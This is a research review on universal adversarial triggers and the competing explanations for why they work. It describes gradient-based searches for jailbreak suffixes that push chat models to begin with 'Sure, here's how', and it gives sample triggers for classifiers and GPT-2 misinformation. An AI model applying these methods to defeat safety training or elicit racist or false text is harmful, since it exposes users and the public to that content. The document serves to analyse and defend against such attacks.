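# What universal adversarial triggers reveal about how generative language models work

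## What a universal trigger is and what its existence could show

A universal adversarial trigger, or universal trigger, is a fixed string of text that pushes a language model toward a chosen kind of output on most of the inputs that contain it. The string usually looks like nonsense to people. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. In one of its demonstrations, adding the words "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Later work turned to chat models, which usually refuse harmful requests. It focuses on suffix triggers, which are universal triggers that come after the request and make the model comply.

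Universal triggers are worth studying for security, and also because they could help explain how models work. An attack that works on a single sentence may depend on a quirk of that sentence, but a string that works almost anywhere should depend on something general about the model. Researchers disagree about what that is.

### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies typically contain from 10,000 to several hundred thousand tokens, according to *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023). A generative model uses the sequence so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

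Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers that training has settled for that token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. The embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about savings. What separates the two uses is the stack of layers that follows. Each layer takes the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ and adds to it in two steps, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write (leaving out some technical details) as

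$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Attention combines information across positions by adding up transformed copies of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, with weights between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each input. The resulting vector at a given layer is the token's hidden representation, and "bank" now has a different one in each sentence.

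Attention is the only way one token can influence the representation of another, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) builds its analysis on this fact. Every explanation of triggers must therefore involve attention, even if the interesting structure turns out to lie elsewhere. In chat models, this influence has a natural bottleneck at the few fixed template tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's message and the reply. A suffix trigger sits just before these tokens.

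Many researchers suspect that models represent properties such as sentiment or harmfulness as directions in the space of hidden representations, with the amount of the property given by how far a vector extends along the direction. For example, the representation (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along that direction is zero. If a direction represents readiness to refuse, a model should stop refusing when that component is erased at every layer. This kind of experiment is a causal test because it changes an internal quantity and observes the output, whereas a correlation would only show that the two vary together.

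### The objective and the search

Wallace and colleagues define a universal trigger through an average. Write $t$ for an input from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ (film reviews, say), $t_{adv}$ for the trigger, $f$ for the model and $\tilde{y}$ for the target output. The best trigger is the one that solves

$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right].$$

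The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives the target a high probability. Because the expectation runs over all inputs, a string that works on only one review has a high loss, but the best string may still fail on a few. Generative models require a looser target because a good model continues the user's text grammatically, so no single continuation fits every input. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues therefore replaced the single target with a set of texts of similar content.

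This definition does not require a trigger to be nonsense. An instruction to answer in French pushes a chat model toward a chosen kind of output on most inputs, which is unsurprising. Wallace and colleagues had to bar sentiment words from their search on film reviews, because otherwise it could return trivial triggers such as "amazing" for getting negative reviews classified as positive. The puzzling triggers are strings that have the effect of an instruction but don't look like one.

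Finding them is awkward because tokens are discrete: there is nothing halfway between two words. Running the model once for every possible replacement at every position would cost far too much, so the search uses an estimate. The gradient of the loss records how fast the loss changes as the current token's embedding moves a little in each coordinate. If the embedding is $e$ and a candidate replacement has embedding $e'$, the estimated change in loss is

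$$(e' - e) \cdot \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}.$$

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the gradient of the loss is (2, −1) and the current embedding is (1, 1). Candidate (0, 1) moves the embedding by (−1, 0), for an estimated change in loss of −2. Candidate (2, 4) moves it by (1, 3), for an estimated change of 2 − 3 = −1. Lower loss is better, so the search ranks (0, 1) first. But the estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, and (2, 4) is more than three times as far from the current embedding, so its true loss could be very different from the estimate. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the estimate only to shortlist candidates, then run the model to measure the actual loss of each one.

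Greedy coordinate gradient, the usual method for finding suffix triggers, works in much the same way. Its loss falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here's how" (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*).

These losses contain no term for meaning, attention weights or any internal direction. If the successful strings nevertheless share such a property, nobody put it there by design, so it is a clue to how the model works. The clue is imperfect because a gradient search finds only some of the strings that would succeed, and those may share a feature that other successful strings lack.

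### Two kinds of generality

"Universal" has meant two things in this literature, and they bear on different claims.

In this report, universality is the share of unseen inputs on which a trigger works, for one model. Ben-Tov and colleagues compute it as a success rate across hundreds of harmful instructions. High universality is evidence that a single model handles many different inputs through some common process that the trigger can disturb. Transfer is a trigger's success on a model that wasn't used to find it. It is evidence about what the two models have in common, such as training data, architecture or learned representations.

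A trigger can work across many requests without transferring between models, and it can transfer without working across many requests. One that works on 90% of requests to model A and on none to model B points to structure in A that B lacks, and its failure on B is not evidence against that structure. A string that defeats both models on a single request is little evidence of how either handles requests in general. The title of the paper by Meade and colleagues is easy to misread on this point. They found that transfer was inconsistent across 13 models, but within some of those models the triggers carried over well to new requests.

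Both quantities depend on the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which a trigger produces the targeted behaviour. A person or an automated judge has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and a judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases counts a rambling non-answer as a success. Models also give some harmful answers without a trigger, so Meade and colleagues report the difference in success rate with and without it.

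### The null explanation

A universal trigger may not expose any structure at all. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of possible strings is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the string's length, which is about 10^90 for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. With so many possible strings, a search may find one that works even if nothing notable explains why.

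A short prompt seems to be enough to control a model's output on a single input. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts to put in front of them. With at most 10 tokens, they could make the passage's true next token the model's top prediction at least 97% of the time. With four or fewer, they could sometimes do the same for a token that had been among the least likely in the vocabulary. They ran a new search for each passage, so none of these prompts is a universal trigger, but the result makes it unsurprising that some string forces some output.

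Fort hypothesizes that a model's vulnerability depends on how many bits of input an attacker controls relative to how many bits of output the attacker wants to fix. In a model with 70 million parameters, he needed about 8 searched tokens to dictate one output token, and at that rate 20 tokens would dictate two or three. When one perturbation has to produce separate targets for $n$ inputs, the length it can dictate for each shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Fort worked out this rule for changes to the model's internal vectors, so applying it to tokens is an extrapolation. If it holds for tokens, a 20-token string could dictate only about a tenth of an output token for each of 25 inputs, which looks like far too little for a universal trigger to exist.

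A trigger can beat the budget because its targets, unlike Fort's, are not arbitrary. "Sure" is the same opening for every request, and it is a fairly ordinary way for a chat model to begin a reply. The inputs and targets therefore overlap, and that overlap is the structure in question.

Testing a trigger on new requests distinguishes luck from structure. Suppose a random string has a one in a thousand chance of working on any given request, independently of how it does on other requests. The fraction of strings that work on all of 25 requests is then 10^−75, which still leaves 10^15 out of 10^90 strings. Success on the 25 requests that guided the search is therefore almost no evidence of structure. On a 26th request, however, each of those lucky strings would again have only a one in a thousand chance of working.

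Some triggers work on unseen inputs, where they should fail if the simplest null explanation, pure luck, were correct. Meade and colleagues fitted 20-token triggers on 25 requests, and for several models the triggers also worked on new requests. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues got similar results when they left user inputs out of the search.

If the test requests are near copies of the ones used in the search, a trigger's success on them is little evidence that it generalises. Meade and colleagues note that 25 of the instructions in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, contain the word "bomb", so they used a more varied subset. Even a fair test on varied requests establishes only that the inputs share something, without identifying what it is.

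### The precedent in image models

The same problem had come up in computer vision a few years earlier. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern of pixel changes that would alter a classifier's label for almost any photograph. Formally, they wanted a vector $v$, no longer than a set limit, such that the label of $x + v$ differs from the label of $x$ for at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of natural images $x$. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that moves the image across the decision boundary, the surface at which the label changes, and then brings the pattern back within the limit.

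Across six networks, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 photographs that were not used to find them. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, still changed the labels that the network GoogLeNet gave to more than 30% of new photographs. A pattern computed on the network VGG-19 also changed the labels of more than half the photographs on each of the other five networks.

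To explain this, they first compared the universal pattern with a random vector of the same length. The pattern fooled one network on 85% of images, and the random vector fooled it on 10%. If the boundaries near different photographs were oriented independently, the best universal pattern would need to be about as long as a random vector that worked as well, but it was at least ten times shorter. For each of many images, they then computed the shortest push across the boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. Most of these pushes lay close to a subspace with few dimensions compared with the space of all images, which means the boundaries around unrelated photographs face in correlated directions.

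Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tested whether this subspace mattered. A random vector drawn from its 100 leading dimensions fooled nearly 38% of a fresh set of images, almost four times the rate for a fully random vector but less than half the rate for the optimised pattern. The correlation therefore explains part of the optimised pattern's success, and the rest comes from choosing a good vector within the subspace. The researchers claim only that the correlation "partly" explains universal perturbations.

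*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) offers another explanation, based on the curvature of the decision boundary. Along certain directions common to many images, the boundary bends toward the image, so a smaller perturbation is enough to cross it. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes other research that found perturbed images correlate strongly with the perturbation and only weakly with the original image. Those researchers concluded that the perturbation contains more dominant features than the image does. The effect therefore had several explanations, all for much the same kind of network, and they did not obviously exclude each other.

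None of these applies directly to text, because a trigger is plainly visible among the other tokens and a generative model has no single boundary between two labels. Researchers can still use the same procedure, comparing the trigger with a random control of equal size, testing it on fresh inputs, and intervening on the supposed cause.

### Six explanations for text

The proposed explanations for how triggers work on language models can overlap, though they make different predictions. A suffix could draw the model's attention away from the request and so keep its activations from moving along a refusal direction. Two of the explanations would then describe different stages of the same event.

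- Wallace and colleagues trace triggers for classifiers to accidental associations between words and labels in the training data. Trigger words that rank among those most strongly tied to the target label would support this, and effective triggers made of words with no such tie would count against it.
- Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, conjecture that a trigger acts like a vector in the region of meaning occupied by the text it elicits. The trigger should then lie nearer to that text than to text on other subjects, and it would be awkward for the conjecture if other strings lay just as near and had no effect.
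- Duan and colleagues hold that unreadable strings can carry content that models are able to use. A model that correctly answers questions about invented facts, when only an unreadable string contains them, would be evidence for this, unless a mere shuffling of the original words served equally well.
- For Ben-Tov and colleagues, suffix triggers work by supplying most of what attention delivers to the template tokens, which crowds out the request. The account would fail if a suffix kept its effect after researchers blocked attention from the suffix to those tokens.
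- Arditi and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a single direction, which suffix triggers suppress. Erasing the direction should then disable refusal with no trigger present; separate directions for separate kinds of refusal, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, count against the word "single".
- Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, study jailbreaks, meaning prompts of any kind that defeat a model's safety training, and propose that these transfer because different models represent the same inputs in similar ways. Transfer should rise when researchers make two models' representations more alike, and a pair of very similar models between which strong jailbreaks failed to transfer would be a counterexample.

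## Triggers for classifiers and GPT-2, traced to patterns in training data

Wallace and colleagues attributed triggers to patterns in the training data, mainly using evidence from classifiers. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so anyone with the training data can use word counts to find which words are associated with each label and check whether the triggers are among them.

### Giveaway words in sentence inference

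The clearest results come from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, which has about 550,000 training pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to classify how they relate. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" follows from it (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral).

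Wallace and colleagues searched for single words to put in front of the hypothesis. Adding "nobody" reduced the ESIM model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%. A second model used in the search, Decomposable Attention, labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The accuracy of a third model, not used in the search, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%.

This weakness probably comes from shortcuts taken by the crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses, three for each premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that they took them. An easy way to contradict a photo caption is to negate it, or to write that the people in it are sleeping. Many of the photos showed dogs, which probably explains why "cat" is common in contradictions. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and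 so couldn't do the task as intended, still got 67.0% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

To find the giveaway words, Gururangan and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\, p(class)}.$$

The fraction divides how often a word and a label occur together by how often they would if they were unrelated. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a word spread evenly across them has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0. A word that occurs only in contradictions has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1. But a word that occurs just three times could reach that maximum by luck, so the researchers added 100 to every word-label count. The rare word then has 103 of its 303 adjusted counts in contradictions, which puts its PMI close to zero, while a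 word with 1,000 uses, all in contradictions, still has a PMI of about 0.93.

"Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, but it occurs in only about 0.1% of the contradictory hypotheses, or perhaps 200 sentences. A model can evidently rely heavily on a word that is rare in its training data.

Other triggers fit the same pattern, though less well for some labels. Wallace and colleagues list ten trigger words for each label an attacker might want. All ten words for contradiction are in the top 3% of words by PMI with that label, and eight of the ten for neutral are in the top 2%. Only five of the ten for entailment are in the top 5%, and one of the other five, "conspicuous", is at the 22nd percentile.

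This is only a correlation, so they also tested whether word counts alone could produce working triggers. They took words with high PMI for contradiction, without any search, and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. The Decomposable Attention model's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked".

The reverse test is less decisive than it appears from those numbers, because entailment predictions are easy to break. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), Song, Yu and colleagues tried 256 random three-word strings on ESIM, and the best of them cut entailment accuracy to 0.36%. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues cut entailment accuracy from 91.0% to 19.6% with the hand-picked word "spaghetti". Such drops may not reflect a flaw in the model, because a hypothesis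 that mentions spaghetti is arguably no longer entailed by a premise that doesn't.

The model's choice of wrong label is better evidence that triggers exploit word associations. Adding "nobody" makes the model label nearly every entailment pair as a contradiction. Adding "sad", one of the modifiers that Gururangan and colleagues associate with neutral hypotheses, makes it label 94.19% of entailment pairs as neutral. Word associations predict both results, but if the model were just fragile to irrelevant words, there would be no reason to expect one wrong label over the other.

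An average random word also lowers accuracy much less than the best of 256. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) tested triggers found on ESIM on a different model, ELECTRA-small. Accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 90.23% to 25.78% with the triggers, but only to 71.20% with random words. Accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 86.70% to 25.76% with the triggers, but by less than three points with random words.

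Verma and Agarwal then trained ELECTRA-small for one more pass on 6,000 examples. Half had triggers in front of the hypothesis, spread evenly over the three labels so that the triggers no longer predicted the label. Afterwards, accuracy with triggers present was 90.13% for entailment and 87.53% for neutral, about the same as without them. This is what the data explanation predicts, but the extra training could teach a model to ignore a word regardless of why the word had been effective. Training a new model on a version of SNLI in which "nobody" did not predict the label would be a cleaner test.

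### Why contradictions resist

Accuracy fell much less on contradiction pairs. The five most effective single words that Wallace and colleagues found cut it by an average of 8 points for ESIM and 18 to 19 points for the other two models. ELECTRA-small lost about 7 points.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is how models recognise entailment. Crowd workers often wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model can therefore learn that shared words signal entailment. A fixed trigger can't exploit this overlap because it is the same for every pair, so it can't copy words from each premise. This would explain why triggers rarely push predictions toward entailment, even when they have a very high PMI with that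 label, as "least" does. It doesn't explain why they so rarely push contradictions to neutral.

Verma and Agarwal propose that contradictory hypotheses already contain many giveaway words, which outweigh the trigger. By their count, the five words most strongly tied to contradiction occur 312 times, against 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. They didn't check whether the contradiction pairs that resist the trigger are the ones containing such words, as they should be if the proposal is right. By Gururangan and colleagues' figures for their own top five words, at most about 6% of contradictory hypotheses contain any of them, so the protection would have to come mostly from many weaker giveaways.

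A longer trigger overcomes much of the resistance. In tests by Song and colleagues, three words found with the method of Wallace and colleagues cut ESIM's accuracy on contradictions from 79.83% to 47.20%, and the five words "mammals tall beings interact near" cut it to 13.44%. Most of these five words are generic, like those crowd workers used when writing entailed hypotheses. So the association account still seems to hold here, though associations add up and a single word may not be enough.

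### Question answering, where associations fall short

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and a model answers each question by marking a stretch of the paragraph. To attack such a model, Wallace and colleagues put a short string in front of the paragraph. The string contained an answer they chose in advance, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where", and the search chose the words around it. They counted an attack as successful only when the model returned exactly the planted answer.

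Wallace and colleagues' explanation is that the models match types. Given a "where" question, a model picks out a place and often gives little weight to the rest of the question. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) had described a related shortcut, in which a question is easy because the passage contains only one candidate of the type that "who" or "how many" asks for. To test their explanation, Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of "why" questions, up from below 50% with complete questions. The other words must therefore have protected the model in the cases where the triggers had failed.

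Type matching can't fully explain the triggers' success, because "new york" is a place whatever surrounds it, yet on its own it succeeded only 16.9% of the time. The surrounding words also matter, and Wallace and colleagues checked whether they too helped indicate the answer. For each question type, they collected the four words before and the four words after the correct answers in the data and ranked them by PMI. They then built twenty triggers per question type by drawing at random from the ten highest-ranked words. The table gives success rates, in percent, on BiDAF, the model they used for the search.

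| Question word | Planted answer alone | Best trigger built from high-PMI words | Trigger found by search | Same trigger with its words shuffled (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 1.7 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 21.2 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 42.9 | 34.8 |

In SQuAD, high-PMI words noticeably helped the attack on "who" questions but hardly helped on the other question types. In SNLI, the same method had matched the results of the trigger search. Wallace and colleagues conclude that basic word associations don't fully explain the SQuAD triggers.

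Word order is one of the things PMI counts miss. "Because" has the highest PMI of any word before the answer to a "why" question, and in the trigger found by search, only a colon separates it from the planted answer. The best trigger built from high-PMI words also contains "because", but five other words come between it and the answer, and the trigger never worked. Shuffling the words of the "why" trigger found by search reduced its success rate almost to zero. The model seems to have learned to rely more on "because" coming right before the answer than on its appearing somewhere nearby.

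Other words in the triggers look like quirks of one model. Some, such as "evergreen" in the trigger for "when" questions, never occur near a correct answer of that type in the data. Removing any single word from a trigger lowered its success rate on BiDAF. But on a variant of BiDAF with different embeddings, shortening the "why" trigger raised its success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%. The search apparently combined a pattern that both models had learned with words that helped only against the first.

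The choice of planted answer hardly mattered. Replacing only "new york" with "los angeles" raised the success rate to 49.2%. The search had found wording that makes almost any place name look like the answer, so the pattern is in the form of the text around an answer rather than in particular facts.

### Triggers found without any data

If triggers reflect patterns in the training data, a trained model should contain those patterns too, and it should be possible to find triggers using only the model. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) did this in *MINIMAL*. They first took a meaningless input such as "the the the" and used gradients to replace its words until the model was as confident as possible that the text belonged to a given class. They call the result a class impression. They then searched for triggers with the standard method, using 400 class impressions instead of the 9,000 real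 SNLI examples it had needed.

For entailment pairs, the search on ESIM with class impressions again returned "nobody". This trigger reduced the model's accuracy to 0.06%, the same as in the comparison search with real examples. The class impressions were nothing like real sentences (one premise begins "gecko robed abroad teetotalers"), but the trigger found on them worked on ordinary English. ESIM's reaction to "nobody" must therefore depend very little on the surrounding words, as a universal trigger requires.

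The association between "nobody" and contradiction therefore comes from the dataset and is stored in the model's weights. Singla and colleagues conclude that researchers can find triggers either by counting words in the data or by searching the model. Both methods lead to "nobody", which is good evidence for the data explanation. If the word worked because of an accident in ESIM's weights, we would have no reason to expect it to top a list of word counts too.

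The match is looser for class impressions as a whole. The SNLI impression words have an average PMI percentile of about 68 to 71 for their own class, while words chosen at random would average about 50. Some of them are among the words most strongly associated with their class in the dataset, but many are not. When Singla and colleagues put impression words from one class in front of real examples of another, accuracy dropped from about 90% to below 10% for some pairs of classes, but by only about ten points for others. The method also does not show which layers or weights hold the association, since it uses only the model's embeddings and outputs.

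### Triggers that read as English

If the data explanation is right, a giveaway word should work just as well in a normal phrase as in gibberish, so there is no reason to think that gibberish itself confuses the model. The best-known triggers are gibberish simply because the search objective doesn't reward fluency.

Song and colleagues tested this with a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search adjusts the numbers but keeps them near their starting point, so the generator's phrases stay close to English. From 256 attempts, they chose a trigger that both fooled the classifier and had a high probability under GPT-2. The phrase "combined energy efficiency" cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.57% to 19.96%. On SNLI, "he was jailed" cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.06%, and "there is no" cut its accuracy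 on neutral pairs from 86.52% to 2.52%.

Human raters judged 44% of these triggers to be natural text, compared with 23% of the triggers from the older method and 83% of real sentences. The new triggers were usually a little weaker than the older ones. But among 256 candidate triggers for negative film reviews, a trigger's fluency had almost no correlation with its effectiveness (−0.08), so triggers don't seem to need to be nonsensical to work, at least for classifiers.

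The SNLI examples have the same problem as "spaghetti". "He was jailed" adds a claim that the premise doesn't support, so a model that stops predicting entailment isn't obviously wrong. The film reviews are a better test because Song and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words, and "combined energy efficiency" doesn't describe a film's quality.

Arockiaraj and colleagues used a simpler method. They kept the search of Wallace and colleagues, but allowed only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalised strings that GPT-2 found improbable. Their triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%, and on negative reviews from 89% to 12%. However, they didn't exclude sentiment words, and one of their best triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A classifier that labels a favourable review negative when those words precede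 it is hardly making an error. The experiment shows that a readable trigger can be strong, but it provides little evidence about hidden regularities in the data.

To repair the classifier, they went through 100 rounds of finding new triggers and retraining it with them, which raised accuracy under attack from 3% to 49%. They conclude that the fault was in the dataset and not in the model. That seems too quick, since retraining changes the model as well, and the repaired classifier still got about half of the attacked reviews wrong. Verma and Agarwal had restored accuracy completely, but on a different task and only against triggers found before the repair. Removing one set of giveaways probably leaves others that another search could find.

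### GPT-2, where nobody ran the test

For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty racist sentences as the target and searched for six tokens that made such sentences more likely from the smallest version, which they list at 117 million parameters. They then had the model write 100 texts with only the trigger as its input, and read them all. By their judgement 63% were explicitly racist. (Their four categories add up to 110% for this model, so at least one of the shares is wrong.)

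Most of the trigger is a jumble of word fragments, but one token names a group of people. On its own, that token led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 texts, so the other tokens matter. Replacing that token with the name of another group still produced racist text. The same trigger also worked on a larger GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, where 58% of the texts were explicitly racist and the writing was more fluent.

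The researchers didn't report how often six random tokens plus the name of a group would produce racist text, so we can't tell from the 2% figure whether these particular fragments matter or any strange context would have a similar effect. The 100 texts contained no user input, so the 63% figure measures only the trigger's effect on its own. The only evidence that the trigger works on whatever a user types is a handful of printed examples.

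Wallace and colleagues attribute the success of triggers generally to failures in models and data, but their analysis covers only SNLI and SQuAD. They did not compute PMI for the GPT-2 trigger, build a trigger from word counts or change the training data. They remark only that the GPT-2 triggers are nonsensical, unlike "because" for a "why" question. Extending the data explanation to GPT-2 is therefore an extrapolation, and the SQuAD results showed that word associations explain less as the task becomes more complicated.

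*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that an automatic scorer rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text as toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive forums. At least 63,000 of the documents had been shared on forums that Reddit later banned or restricted. The same study found that further training on non-toxic text was one of the best ways to make GPT-2 less toxic, though some prompts still led it to produce toxic text. These findings explain how GPT-2 was able to write racist text, but not why six particular tokens should trigger it. The study didn't test any triggers on the retrained model.

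*The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star* (2021) came closest to a test by repeating the search on other subjects. Heidenreich and Williams looked for triggers that would make GPT-2 write about vaccine safety, climate change, a flat Earth or the debunked PizzaGate conspiracy theory. For each topic they wrote target sentences that supported a claim, opposed it or did both, and found 50 triggers for each version. On average, 73% to 88% of the generated texts were on topic for vaccines and climate change, compared with 17% to 50% for PizzaGate and 6% to 19% for the flat Earth.

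The opinions in these texts often didn't match those in the target sentences. Climate triggers tended to produce text that accepted human-caused climate change, even when the target sentences denied it, and vaccine triggers tended to produce anti-vaccine text, even when the target sentences defended vaccines. Perhaps a trigger brings up a topic, and GPT-2 then writes about it the way its training text most often did. This would also be an explanation from training data, but unlike the one for SNLI, it would depend on what GPT-2 writes about a topic rather than on a link between the topic and the trigger's tokens. Heidenreich and Williams suggest only that GPT-2 may reflect the separate online communities in which people discuss the fringe topics. They didn't count how often each topic or opinion occurs in the training text, so either idea could be wrong.

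## GPT-2 triggers compared with the text they elicit

Subhash and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-2 instead of in its training data. They conjecture that a trigger acts like a vector in its target text's region of meaning. If so, GPT-2 would represent the gibberish much as it represents a meaningful racist sentence, and would continue both in similar ways. They had first expected attention to concentrate on trigger tokens, but found no conclusive evidence of this in a sentiment classifier. A series of small changes to one trigger led them to the explanation based on meaning.

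### Changing the words of one trigger

Subhash and colleagues used the trigger that Wallace and colleagues had found for eliciting racist text. They don't name the model they tested, but it may have been Meta's OPT-350M, on which the trigger also works. They read the outputs by hand and acknowledge that results from a single trigger may not generalise.

The trigger has four space-separated words, the last of which names a racial group. Deleting words from the left made racist output steadily rarer. Of the 24 possible orderings, 6 keep that word at the end, and 5 of those produced coherent racist text, compared with only 1 of the other 18. The order of the first three words apparently made little difference.

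They then replaced the trigger's final word. Names of other racial groups still led to offensive text, as in the original experiments. Nationalities did too, although they did not appear in the target sentences. Of 100 random English words, only 5 led to problematic output, including "dangerous" and "fiery". Words from the target sentences had no consistent effect in the final position, so a trigger doesn't work simply by repeating part of its target.

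These results fit a simpler account, in which the last word sets the subject and the others set the tone. The last word may be important in other prompts too. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, searched for ten-token nonsense prompts that made the model Pythia-6.9B write a particular sentence. Replacing the last token nearly always stopped the model from writing that sentence, and the same was true of ordinary English prompts. Some of the other words kept their usual meaning. In one nonsense prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

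Token order mattered more in Rakotonirina and colleagues' experiment. When they shuffled every token except the last, the output had an average overlap score of 0.06 with the original sentence, where 1 is a perfect match. This may be because their prompts had to produce one exact sentence, whereas any racist text counts as a success for the GPT-2 trigger.

### Measuring where the trigger lies

To test the geometric idea, Subhash and colleagues collected ten groups of sentences:

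- four versions of the trigger, three of them with a different racial group as the last word
- the racist sentences used to find the trigger
- other racist text
- seven groups written by ChatGPT: random sentences, positive sentences about Black people, white people, Asians and Muslims, and sentences about climate change and Donald Trump.

They ran each sentence through the smallest GPT-2 and took the final-layer vector $h_i$ at each of its $n$ tokens. Averaging these gave one vector of 768 numbers per sentence:

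$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i.$$

They then used UMAP, a method for representing such vectors with fewer numbers while keeping neighbours together. UMAP links each vector to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives a neighbour at distance $d$ the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{d-\rho}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance to the closest neighbour, and UMAP adjusts $\sigma$ for each vector so that the vector's weights add up to $\log_2 k$. It then places strongly linked points close together in the smaller space and unlinked points apart.

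In three dimensions, the triggers, their target sentences and the other racist text formed a tight cluster, visibly separate from the other groups. The pattern was stable over a reasonable range of UMAP settings. Subhash and colleagues also kept up to 250 dimensions and tried four distance measures, and on average the triggers were still closest to the two groups of racist text.

These checks are not fully independent, because all of them come after UMAP. The 250 dimensions are UMAP's output, not a subset of the original 768. UMAP also can't show that a very small group is isolated. With $k = 15$, a trigger's weights must add up to $\log_2 15$, or about 3.9. The other three triggers can supply at most 3, so at least 0.9 must go to sentences from other groups, however far away they are. The method can therefore suggest that racist text was the nearest kind of text to the triggers, but not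 that it was close to them.

Computing distances directly between the 768-number vectors would have avoided this problem. Subhash and colleagues also tried the reduction methods PCA and t-SNE, but present the UMAP results because they found them the most useful. They warn that dimensionality reduction may give an incomplete picture.

### Topic and stance

The same researchers repeated the measurement with two other triggers: an anti-vaccination trigger they found through their own search, and a flat-Earth trigger, "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally", from Heidenreich and Williams. Both triggers were closer on average to their target sentences than to most other groups, but they were also near sentences with the opposite stance. The texts they elicited were also mixed, and some defended vaccination or a round Earth. This fits the geometric account, in which a trigger located in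 a topic's region should elicit text about that topic without determining the text's stance.

Heidenreich and Williams had already found that stance is harder to control than topic. They generated about 12,000 texts, 20 from each trigger. The best triggers for vaccines and climate change kept all 20 texts on topic. The best for the flat Earth kept 55% to 75% on topic, depending on the stance of the target, and the best for PizzaGate kept 50% to 95%.

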